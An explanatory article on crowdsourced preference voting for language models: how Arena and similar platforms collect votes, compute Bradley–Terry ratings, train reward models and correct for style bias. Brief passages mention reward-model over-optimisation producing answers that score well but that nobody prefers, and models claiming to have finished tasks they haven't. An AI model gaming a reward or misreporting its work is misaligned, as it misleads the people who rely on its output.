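# Crowdsourced human preference data for language models: keeping it useful and keeping it coming

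## How blind voting on model answers works

Crowdsourced human preference data record which answer people preferred when shown two or more from language models, along with the question and the answers themselves. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of what people ask them for, such as a condolence letter or a plan for a week in Lisbon, has no answer key, so software cannot mark it as easily as a multiple-choice test. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) cited this difficulty as their reason for asking people to compare answers in pairs, and they opened a public website where anyone could take part.

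The site, now called Arena, became the largest of its kind. The word "arena" is now also a general term for a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models and to train later ones. Model developers quote the rankings when they launch products.

### One vote from start to finish

Visitors write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, preset none because they wanted the questions to stay varied. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, as A and B. Because visitors don't choose the pair, someone who favors one company can't simply select its model and vote for it. Visitors who see no difference between the answers can continue the conversation with the same two models until they see one.

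The visitor clicks one of four buttons to choose A, choose B, declare a tie or say that "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a log of 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%. The other votes, about 64%, were decisive, meaning that they picked one answer over the other. Visitors compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues note, it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard.

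The models' names appear only after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not affect the ranking. The conversation can also reveal a model's identity, for example if a visitor asks who made it, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or a company.

The visitor can then continue the same chat with two newly drawn models. Both receive the winning answer as part of their conversation history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each receives the history from its own side. Later votes therefore partly measure how well a model continues text that another model wrote. LMArena (2025), as the company then called itself, reported that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes. Counting the later votes lowered the ratings of Google's Gemini models and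 raised the rating of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each vote is stored as one row in a table. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) writes the row as (x, yᵢ, yⱼ, mᵢ, mⱼ, l): the prompt, the two answers, the two models and the label. The 140,000 records that LMArena released in July 2025 also include the vote's place in its session, tags for subjects such as mathematics and creative writing, and counts of length and formatting. Those counts are used for style control, which fits ratings so that a model earns no credit for long or heavily formatted answers. None of the key fields records why the voter chose an answer. A vote for A may mean that A was correct, that A was friendlier, or that B took too long to get to the point.

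### From votes to a ranking

A raw win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives every model one rating and predicts each contest from the difference between two ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the ratings of models i and j. If i leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64, so model i should win about 64% of the decisive votes between the two. Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives ten-to-one odds, or 91%. The constants 10 and 400 follow the chess rating convention and appear in Arena's own notebook code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces.

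A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. In the plain version of this method, each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. Two models that were never paired still get comparable ratings through the opponents they share. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair, so that the platform's choice of pairs does not bias the result. Adding the same amount to every rating would change no prediction, so someone has to fix the scale by hand. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena did this by holding one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

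The formula achieves this efficiency by making the strong assumption that a single number describes a model. If one model is better at code and another at poetry, their ratings depend on how often visitors happen to ask for each.

Before adopting this method, Arena ranked models with the online Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the research group that ran the site, explained that Arena switched because most models stay fixed, the full history of votes is available, and the order of the games should not matter. The new ratings were more stable and had more accurate margins of error.

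Ties fit the formula badly, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which shrinks rating gaps. If a model wins 64 decisive votes against an opponent and loses 36, it has a 100-point lead. Adding 30 ties, roughly the proportion in the log that Chen and colleagues used, brings its score to 79 out of 130, or 61%. Its lead falls to about 76 points, even though the decisive votes are the same. Converting published ratings back into win rates therefore requires knowing how the platform treated ties.

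Ratings also have margins of error, which matter more than the order near the top of the table. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source code behind the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in the July 2025 data with 1124 points. It leads the runner-up by 26 points, which the formula converts to an expected win rate of 54%. Grok 4 is third with 1093 points and a 95% interval from 1078 to 1108. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places that the intervals allow. Grok 4's would run from second to eighth among the ten models in the sample.

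### From votes to a trained model

According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers to help them build better models. A ranking can be computed from the names of the two models and the verdict in each vote, but training also requires the prompt and the answers. The log that Chen and colleagues analysed contained neither, so it can be used for a leaderboard but not for training.

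One established way to use the votes is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The developer trains it on pairs of answers from the vote records until the answer people preferred tends to get the higher score. The Bradley–Terry formula applies again, with a score for each answer in place of a rating for each model. The chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 predict a 73% chance. Arena trained such a model in 2026 and uses differences between its scores to predict votes.

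The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This process repeats without further voting, so people's earlier votes affect it only through the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a reward model only approximates human taste, and long optimisation against it can produce answers that score well but that no voter would choose.

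Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It works on the recorded pairs themselves and lowers this quantity, averaged over all of them:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The prompt is x, the preferred answer is y_w and the rejected answer is y_l. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When training starts, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the copy, and β controls how closely the model must stay to the copy. DPO is easier to run than RLHF, but in its basic form it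 learns only from answers already in the records, whereas a reward model can score answers that nobody has voted on.

The simplest versions of reward model training and DPO use only votes that pick a winner. They discard ties and "both are bad" votes, which made up more than a third of the votes Arena's visitors cast in 2023 and 2024.

### Four sources of human preference

Visitors to an arena vote without pay and get free use of many models in return. They ask whatever they want and leave when they like. The 2024 Arena dataset that Chiang and colleagues describe held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. The platform therefore collects votes from many people but very little information about any one of them.

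Paid annotators are fewer, and each contributes more. An Anthropic dataset in the same comparison held 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or roughly 2,400 each. An employer can train such a group, give it written criteria and check its work, but the data reflect a small group's taste and are expensive to collect. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 models.

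A thumbs up or down in a chatbot product costs the company almost nothing and comes from someone with a real task. But the user normally sees one answer, knows whose product it came from, and compares it with whatever they expected. The rating is therefore an absolute verdict, closer to Arena's "both are bad" button than to a choice between A and B. To learn which of two models is better, the company has to compare approval rates from different users asking different questions.

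Forum users vote on posts as part of their ordinary conversations, and developers can make preference pairs from those votes by taking two replies to the same question and treating the one with more votes as preferred. The replies usually come from people, not models, and voters can see the author's name and the running score. Because earlier replies have longer to collect votes, careful developers keep only the pairs in which the later reply has more votes. Such votes can help train a reward model, but they cannot rank language models whose answers were never posted.

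### Arena from 2023 to 2026

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, as a project of LMSYS, a research collective that had also built the open model Vicuna. It gathered 4,700 votes on nine models in its first week, in spring 2023, and had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. In September 2024, LMSYS gave the project its own website to make it more independent (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

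In April 2025 LMArena's team announced that it was forming a company, explaining that some members had just graduated and wanted to keep working on the site. Until then, grants and donations from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google's Kaggle and others had paid for the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). The company's founders were Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and Ion Stoica, the professor who had advised them, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The company promised to stay neutral between model developers, who have since become its customers.

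In January 2026 LMArena shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM", for language model. The site now also ranks systems that make images and video or carry out tasks in several steps. Later that year Arena (2026) reported totals of more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

### What votes have to be

Whether they feed a leaderboard or a reward model, votes must be numerous, careful and recent.

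A single vote carries little information, so rating a model takes many of them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Even if all 1,000 are decisive, and the opponents have known ratings and are about as strong as the model, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so reducing it to 5 points takes about 18,500 votes, which have to be collected afresh for each new model.

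It is harder to get visitors to vote carefully, since they gain nothing by reading both answers to the end. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in a public set of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking. Chiang and colleagues, however, found that Arena's crowd agreed well with expert raters. Both findings can hold, because a crowd can be right on the whole even if the order of closely matched models depends on a small share of its votes.

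Finally, votes reflect the voters, questions and competing models of the time when they were cast. In June 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 service switched from its March version to a newer one, and Arena stopped showing the March version. That December the March version's rating was still 49 points higher than the newer version's. People may have preferred it, but LMSYS saw two other possible explanations. The voters and their questions might have changed since the spring, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July. The old votes could not show which explanation was right, so LMSYS put the March version back online. After about 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

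## Recruiting voters and paying for the service

A platform that needs new votes for every new model needs a constant supply of visitors. Each vote requires at least two model answers, and someone has to pay for the computing even if the visitor doesn't vote. Visitors also need a reason to come, since most people who want to ask a chatbot a question already have access to one.

Four platforms have tried different ways to attract voters and fund the service. Arena gives visitors free access to models and sells analysis to the companies that make them. The French state pays for compar:IA. Yupp, a venture-backed start-up, paid its voters and closed within a year. Scale AI's SEAL Showdown shows comparisons to people already using an ordinary chat.

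### Arena: visitors use it free, developers pay

Arena attracts voters mainly by offering free use of leading models, some of which otherwise require a subscription. Curiosity about the hidden model names also helps, especially since developers test some unreleased models on the site under codenames. In August 2025, Arena revealed that a popular image model its visitors knew as "Nano Banana" was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

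Keeping those visitors is harder. Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* summarises an interview recorded in December 2025, in which Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, credited sign-in and saved chat histories with bringing people back, but called users fickle and said they could leave at any moment. By then, half of users were logged in. A quarter worked in software, so the crowd is large but doesn't represent the general public.

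LMArena raised $100 million in 2025 and planned to spend most of it on inference, the computing needed to run models, because its site had so much traffic. In January 2026 it reported 60 million conversations a month, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (2026). Angelopoulos said that only a company could pay for a site of this size.

Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Model developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how Arena's visitors judge particular models. According to the investment research firm Sacra, the bill depends on how many evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts a customer runs through the platform. Annualised revenue was $30 million in December 2025 and passed $100 million in June 2026, Angelopoulos announced in *$100M in eight months*.

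"Annualised" means that the company scales a recent period's sales up to a year. The result is a reasonable forecast for subscriptions but a weaker one for Arena, whose customers buy as they go. The Next Web reported that Angelopoulos acknowledges that the income is not recurring. If developers released fewer models for a few months, or tested them elsewhere, the income could fall quickly.

Investors have accepted that risk. In January 2026 they invested $150 million in Arena at a $1.7 billion valuation, which Reuters reported was triple its valuation about eight months earlier. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

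Arena's revenue works out to roughly $1.50 for each unpaid vote. Its published vote total rose from about 3 million in late April 2025 to 82 million in late June 2026, an average of 5.6 million a month, and revenue of $100 million a year is $8.3 million a month. The figure for June 2026 was probably lower than $1.50, because traffic had doubled since January and the number of votes had presumably grown with it.

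### compar:IA: a public service

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate, DINUM, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024 to collect preference data in French, which is scarce in public datasets. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a site that asks as little of its visitors as possible. People tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data and start typing. There is no account, payment, badge or leaderboard of voters. In return, they can use 104 models free, and after voting they see the models' names and an estimate of the electricity the answers used.

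Much of the recruiting happens through teachers. Pix, a national online platform that tests and certifies digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026. That would be about five times the 300,000 visitors the site had received by February of that year. More than 1,400 people have also registered to lead workshops where groups discuss and compare models' answers.

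This gives the ministry a supply of voters that costs little to recruit and doesn't depend on which model is in the news. It also affects what they ask. Science and education together account for about 32% of the topic labels on the site's prompts, and Termignon and colleagues suspect that use in schools has inflated the share. Confidential work questions are rare because visitors know the government may publish whatever they type.

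In its first phase, compar:IA ran on donated credits for model use from Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and two French cloud companies, Scaleway and OVH. Credits let a small team build a prototype quickly, but the donor decides when they run out. The project now buys model answers through commercial services that charge by the amount of text. This makes costs predictable, but the site now depends on a ministry's budget instead of suppliers' donations.

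By 7 February 2026, visitors had written more than 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes. Spread evenly over 104 models, those votes would give each model about 4,800 comparisons, enough for a margin of error of roughly 10 rating points if every vote were decisive. A national site with a small fraction of Arena's traffic can therefore produce a usable but coarse ranking. The government is now extending the service to other European languages, starting with Danish.

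### Yupp: voters with a wage

Yupp launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in Arena. Users typed a prompt, received several answers, and said which they preferred and why. This earned them credits, which they could spend on more model use or exchange for cryptocurrency or cash. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), better feedback earned more credits at launch.

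Failory's *Paid to use AI* reports that Yupp had more than 1.3 million users and collected millions of preference signals a month, and that several AI developers were already paying for access. On 31 March 2026 the founders, Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne, nevertheless announced that they were closing the business. In the announcement, quoted in TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching*, they wrote that "we didn't reach a strong enough product-market fit", partly because models had improved so much in a few months.

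Failory puts more weight on the move from chatbots to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Yupp had built a product for comparing chat replies just as developers' interest was shifting. Arena faced the same shift but had other income while it adapted. It launched an Agent Mode in about May 2026, and a month later the mode was handling more than 5 million turns a month.

Yupp's costs were also different because it paid voters as well as paying for the answers, so both expenses grew as it collected more feedback. Its 1.3 million users and paying developers were evidently not enough to keep it open. The founders' explanation concerns demand for the product, so it is hard to tell whether these costs hastened the closure.

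### SEAL Showdown: a question in the middle of a chat

Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Its *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a chat application in which registered users talk to whichever model they like. The application occasionally offers a comparison of two answers. Users can skip it only before seeing either answer, so they can't drop out because a favourite model has done badly.

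Users who accept see one answer from their current model and one from an opponent, with the models' names hidden. They choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The chat then continues from the winning answer, and the application suggests switching to the model that wrote it. Voters bring their own questions and don't have to visit a special website. The current model would have answered anyway, so a comparison adds the cost of only one answer, while a site built only for voting has to pay for two.

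The disadvantage is that users' habits affect the pairings, because one of the two models is always the one the person was already using, and most chats were with GPT-4.1. Scale AI counteracts this by choosing pairs that lack data and then looking for users who are talking to one of the two models. Its rating formula also includes a term for any advantage or disadvantage a model has from being the one already in use.

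Scale AI presents these voters as casual users in a natural setting. They are verified, with one account per person, and their median age is 31. Scale AI worked out from their résumés that about 89% have at least some college education. People don't normally give a chatbot their résumé, so the pool may contain many people who signed up to do paid annotation for the company and are used to judging answers.

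The technical report gives percentages of users and battles instead of totals. The margins of error in its first ranking, from September 2025, average about ±6.5 points. If these are 95% intervals, they imply roughly 11,000 comparisons for each of the 13 models, or about 70,000 in all, since each comparison involves two models.

### How many votes the traffic yields

It is tempting to divide each platform's votes by its traffic and see which recruits best.

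| Platform and period | Votes | Traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, to April 2025 | 3 million | tens of millions of pairings shown | at most 15 per 100 pairings |
| Arena, to June 2026 | 82 million | 700 million conversations | 12 per 100 conversations |
| compar:IA, to February 2026 | 250,000 | 600,000 prompts | 42 per 100 prompts |
| Yupp, before closing | millions a month | 1.3 million users | at least 1.5 per user a month |

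The figures can't support that comparison. Arena's 700 million conversations include chats with a single model of the visitor's choice, which offer no pair to vote on, so its rate of 12 votes per 100 conversations understates how often people vote when they can. The older figure is a better guide because it counts pairings. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so visitors voted on at most 15% of the pairs Arena showed them.

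The compar:IA ratio is votes per prompt, so a conversation with four prompts and one vote counts as 25 votes per 100 prompts, even though the visitor did everything the site asked. But Termignon and colleagues at one point include reactions to individual messages in the total of 250,000, and a visitor can leave several of those in one conversation, which would raise the ratio. The ratio also reflects use in classrooms, where a teacher may have told everyone to vote. Yupp's figure is per registered user, and many registered users of any service are inactive, so its active users must have voted more often than the figure in the table.

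Even Arena's reported totals are uncertain. The day Arena announced 82 million votes, The Next Web reported more than 10 million evaluations, possibly confusing votes with the site's 10 million monthly visitors. In October, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, repeated Arena's claim of tens of millions of visitors a month. The audience may have at least doubled since June, or the company may have changed how it counts visitors.

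An operator who wants to know whether a change to the site brings in more votes should divide votes by the number of complete pairs shown, and keep that definition fixed. If people who see little difference between two answers tend to leave without pressing "tie", the recorded votes exaggerate the gaps between models.

### Few voters come back

The best public evidence on return visits comes from the 2023–24 Arena log, which Chen and colleagues used to test whether voters' standards were rising. The log contains votes from about 492,000 voter identifiers, fewer than four votes each. They looked more closely at the 70% of votes in which neither model's version ever changed, which they call frozen pairs.

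Only 6% of the identifiers that voted on frozen pairs (24,508) appeared over a period of at least a month. They cast 29% of the votes, about 15 each, while the other 94% averaged 2.4 votes each. The most active 1%, some 4,000 identifiers, cast 22% of the votes, or about 70 each.

LMSYS derived each identifier from the network address of the voter's connection, so identifiers don't correspond exactly to people. Someone who votes from home, from the office and on a phone can look like three people who each came once, which makes voters seem less likely to return than they are. A university that sends all its traffic through one address can look like a single very active voter, which makes voting seem more concentrated than it is. Anyone who first appeared in the last month of the log also had no time to qualify as a returning voter. The 6% figure is therefore probably too low, but the true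 figure would have to be several times higher for most voters to count as regulars.

Showdown's votes are less concentrated. About 60% of its participants had taken part in three or fewer comparisons, and users with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of the total. This is probably partly because an enthusiast on Arena can start one battle after another, whereas a Showdown user has to wait for the application to offer a comparison. Scale AI also measured this when its leaderboard was new, so users had had little time to build up large counts. compar:IA can't produce such figures because it keeps only short-lived session identifiers, which protect visitors' privacy but prevent the ministry from distinguishing returning voters from new ones.

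Low return rates make recruitment a permanent expense. Suppose a platform wants to rate 100 models to within 5 points, which takes about 18,500 decisive votes per model. Each vote counts for two models, so the platform needs about 925,000 decisive votes in total. At the 3.7 votes per identifier in Arena's log, that would take about 250,000 voters, and more in practice because ties and "both are bad" votes aren't decisive. When new models replace the old ones, the platform has to recruit most of its voters anew.

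Only the regulars vote often enough for the platform to judge their reliability, but nothing guarantees that their taste matches everyone else's.

### Whether pay attracts volume or care

The case against paying for votes is that a flat rate per vote rewards carelessness. Reading two long answers properly may take two minutes, so someone who clicks at random every five seconds earns 24 times as much per hour. Rewards that can be turned into cash also attract people who have no question to ask and write prompts only to vote on the answers.

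Yupp responded by offering to pay more for better feedback, but better feedback is hard to recognise. Users wrote their own prompts, so normally nobody else judged the same pair of answers, and there was no answer key. A platform like this has to rely on indirect signs, such as how long a user took or how detailed the written reason was, and people who want the money can learn to produce them. The rule SiliconANGLE reported was the company's description of its own scheme, so it doesn't show that careful users earned more.

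Termignon and colleagues make the opposite claim for compar:IA, arguing that votes are more likely to reflect spontaneous interest because visitors get no reward. This is plausible for an adult who finds the site alone, but less convincing for a pupil working through a set exercise. Spontaneous interest also doesn't guarantee attention, and Termignon and colleagues concede that some users may not read both answers before voting.

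Paid and unpaid voters also differ less than they seem to, because Arena's visitors get something too, the use of the models. The incentive to vote dishonestly depends on whether people must vote to get the reward. Arena's visitors can use the models without voting, so they gain very little from a dishonest vote. However, they must vote to see the models' names, and a random vote reveals them just as well as a considered one.

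Comparing the platforms can't settle whether pay leads to hasty votes, because the platforms also differ in audience, prompts, models and design. A single site could test this by offering credits to a random half of its visitors, showing some comparisons a second time with the two answers swapped, and counting how often people in each half contradicted themselves. Until someone does this, the arithmetic is good reason to expect hasty votes wherever each vote earns money. Yupp's closure isn't proof of them, though, because its founders blamed weak demand for their product, not the quality of the data.

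### When the ranked companies are the customers

The companies with the most to gain from a high place on Arena's leaderboard also provide much of its income. In March 2026, TechCrunch asked the founders in the podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic was a conflict of interest. The question has become more important since October, when Arena released, along with its funding round, a ranking of how well models behave, including whether they take actions nobody asked for or claim to have finished tasks they haven't. According to IT之家, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party for such tests and that it is taking on that role.

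According to Latent Space, Arena defends itself by describing its public leaderboard as effectively a charity. It says developers can't pay to add or remove a model, and the scores come from the votes of millions of visitors. The founders call this "structural neutrality".

The defence works fairly well against the crudest suspicion, that Arena sells higher scores. Voters don't know which models they are judging and the rating method is public, so to sell a customer 20 extra points Arena would have to tamper with votes or with how it samples models. A single proven sale would also make Arena's analyses worth much less to every customer, since developers pay for them because others believe its rankings.

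A promise not to sell leaderboard places works less well against influence through the rules. Arena decides which models to show and how often, which votes to exclude, and how to correct for length and formatting. These choices can move customers up or down without any bad intent, as they did when the company counted votes from later in a session. Researchers at Cohere, a developer of language models, have argued that Arena's rules on private testing favoured some companies, which Arena disputes. The promise doesn't address their complaint, which was about unequal rules.

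The way customers pay makes the problem worse. A developer that buys evaluations as it needs them can stop next month if it dislikes a change of method, and a few large laboratories may account for much of the revenue. Arena could reduce the suspicion by publishing how much of its income comes from each company it ranks, and by announcing changes of method before anyone can see whom they help. In February 2026 it began funding independent research on AI evaluation. That research might expose faults in Arena's methods, but the funding also gives some of the people best qualified to criticise Arena a financial tie to it.

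The other platforms also have financial ties to model developers. Yupp took money from developers, and Scale AI sells them data. compar:IA is now the most independent, since it earns nothing from the companies it ranks, but it used to rely on donated credits. Two of the early donors, Google and Microsoft, develop models themselves.

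## Checking what voters reward

Even an independent platform with honest voters can publish a misleading ranking if people choose answers that only look good. Voters can see bold headings and lists at a glance, but they may need a web search to find a wrong date. Vote records don't include voters' reasons, so researchers have to infer them. Some have asked experts to judge the same answers, and others have measured which features of an answer correlate with winning.

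### When experts judge the same answers

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS took 160 random battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, both weaker models. Graduate students judged the answers again without seeing the models' names, spending three to five minutes on each battle and looking up the facts. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the expert and the models, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the gap between the two sets of rates to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly when the question had no single right answer.

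High agreement was easy to reach, though, because the models were so unevenly matched. One expert preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 89% of their battles, so a voter who somehow picked GPT-4 Turbo every time without reading the answers would have agreed with that expert about 89% of the time. The real voters agreed 73% of the time. High agreement on such pairs doesn't show that voters can tell two good answers apart.

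The win rates from the same battles are more useful. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against Llama was 81% with the voters and 87% and 89% with the two experts. On the rating scale, that is a lead of about 250 points with the voters and 330 to 370 with the experts. The voters' mistakes made the gap look smaller but didn't change which model ranked higher.

*VisionArena* (2024), a study of votes on questions about images, used a fairer sample, with five battles for every pair of models. Four doctoral students labelled 516 battles, and the ratings computed from their labels had a correlation of 0.88 with those computed from the public's votes. In a subset of 100 battles, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. A single verdict is therefore unreliable, even from an expert, but averaging many verdicts can still put models in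 roughly the right order.

Averaging votes only cancels out errors that are equally likely to favor either model. If most voters like long answers, wordy models consistently benefit, and collecting more votes only measures that advantage more precisely.

### What Surge AI's 52% could mean

Surge AI, a company that sells data annotation, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Another voter preferred an answer that gave the wrong scene for a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI blames voters who skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emoji.

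Surge AI's post doesn't explain how the company chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how they treated ties. The treatment of ties matters most because, if all 500 votes picked a winner, the voters agreed with Surge AI 48% of the time, slightly less often than coin flips would have. That rate is hard to reconcile with the 72% agreement in *VisionArena*, or with ratings that track experts' ratings so closely.

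If the sample included ties, the 48% agreement rate is much less alarming, because it isn't far below the rates in *VisionArena*. With ties counted, users and experts there agreed only 56% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 59% of the time.

Surge AI also has a commercial reason to criticize free votes, since it sells the alternative. Its examples can still be right, and anyone can check the one about the cake pan. But they only show that voters sometimes reward false answers. Until the company explains how it arrived at the 52% figure, readers can't use it to judge how often that happens.

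Planting errors makes for a cleaner test, because the researchers know in advance which answers contain false statements. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had people compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Crowd annotators gave the flawed answers similar ratings, which suggests that they did little fact-checking. Experts checked more diligently but still missed errors. Both groups were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, so arena visitors who care about the answer might do better.

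### Citations that don't support the claim

In March 2025 Arena opened a section for models that search the web and cite their sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 12,652 votes that visitors cast in the section's first seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win. This is reassuring if voters opened the links, but they may have taken a row of links as a sign of careful research.

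To find out, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model break the answers into claims, each paired with the web page it cited. The model then labelled each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry formula, alongside the models' ratings.

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Most voters don't seem to have checked whether the citations supported the answer.

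This evidence has limits. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were about the right subject but didn't quite support the claim, and a voter who opened one might reasonably have been satisfied. The result is also only a correlation. A model that cites many pages may also write fuller answers, and voters may have liked that instead.

Another experiment by Miroyan and colleagues suggests that voters do respond to substance. They entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena twice, once with web search and once without, and hid the citations. The two versions were almost even over 544 battles, with 143 wins with search and 156 without. But voters preferred the version with search on factual questions. Its answers contained more precise dates, names and figures. Such details usually indicate a better answer, though they can also make a wrong one more convincing.

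### How style control works

Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, adds measured differences in presentation to the formula that predicts each vote:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)$$

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in a feature f, such as length. γ_f is the weight voters appear to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The platform fits all the β and γ values together, then ranks the models by β alone.

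LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method at Arena with four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The method measures length in tokens, the word fragments that models write in, and divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

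Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249 for a difference of one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between two answers. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts this to 43 rating points. Between equally strong models, an answer longer by this amount would win 56% of the time. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain lists and the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

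On the August 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment dropped OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o mini's original high rank had surprised many people. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes its success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also to Claude refusing too many requests. The formula rightly doesn't count refusals as style, since a visitor who gets no answer has good reason to vote for the other model.

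Correcting for style requires choosing which features count as style. Arena later added emoji and tone, which lowered xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat them 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some visitors typed requests such as "Roast me". Correcting for tone can therefore take away credit that a model deserves for following instructions.

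Scale AI also corrects for loading time in its own arena, because slower answers tended to win. Its researchers suspect that people subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of deeper thought. But they allow that something else may explain the pattern, and slower models may give better answers.

### What 137,293 French votes show

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most thorough published analysis of style in an arena. It uses the 137,293 decisive French-language votes in the July 2026 release from compar:IA, a French arena that Zilinskas works on. The researchers measured only the text on screen when the visitor voted, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They then estimated how much each feature changed the odds of winning, first alone, then controlling for other formatting, and finally controlling for length and language as well.

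| Difference of one standard deviation | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

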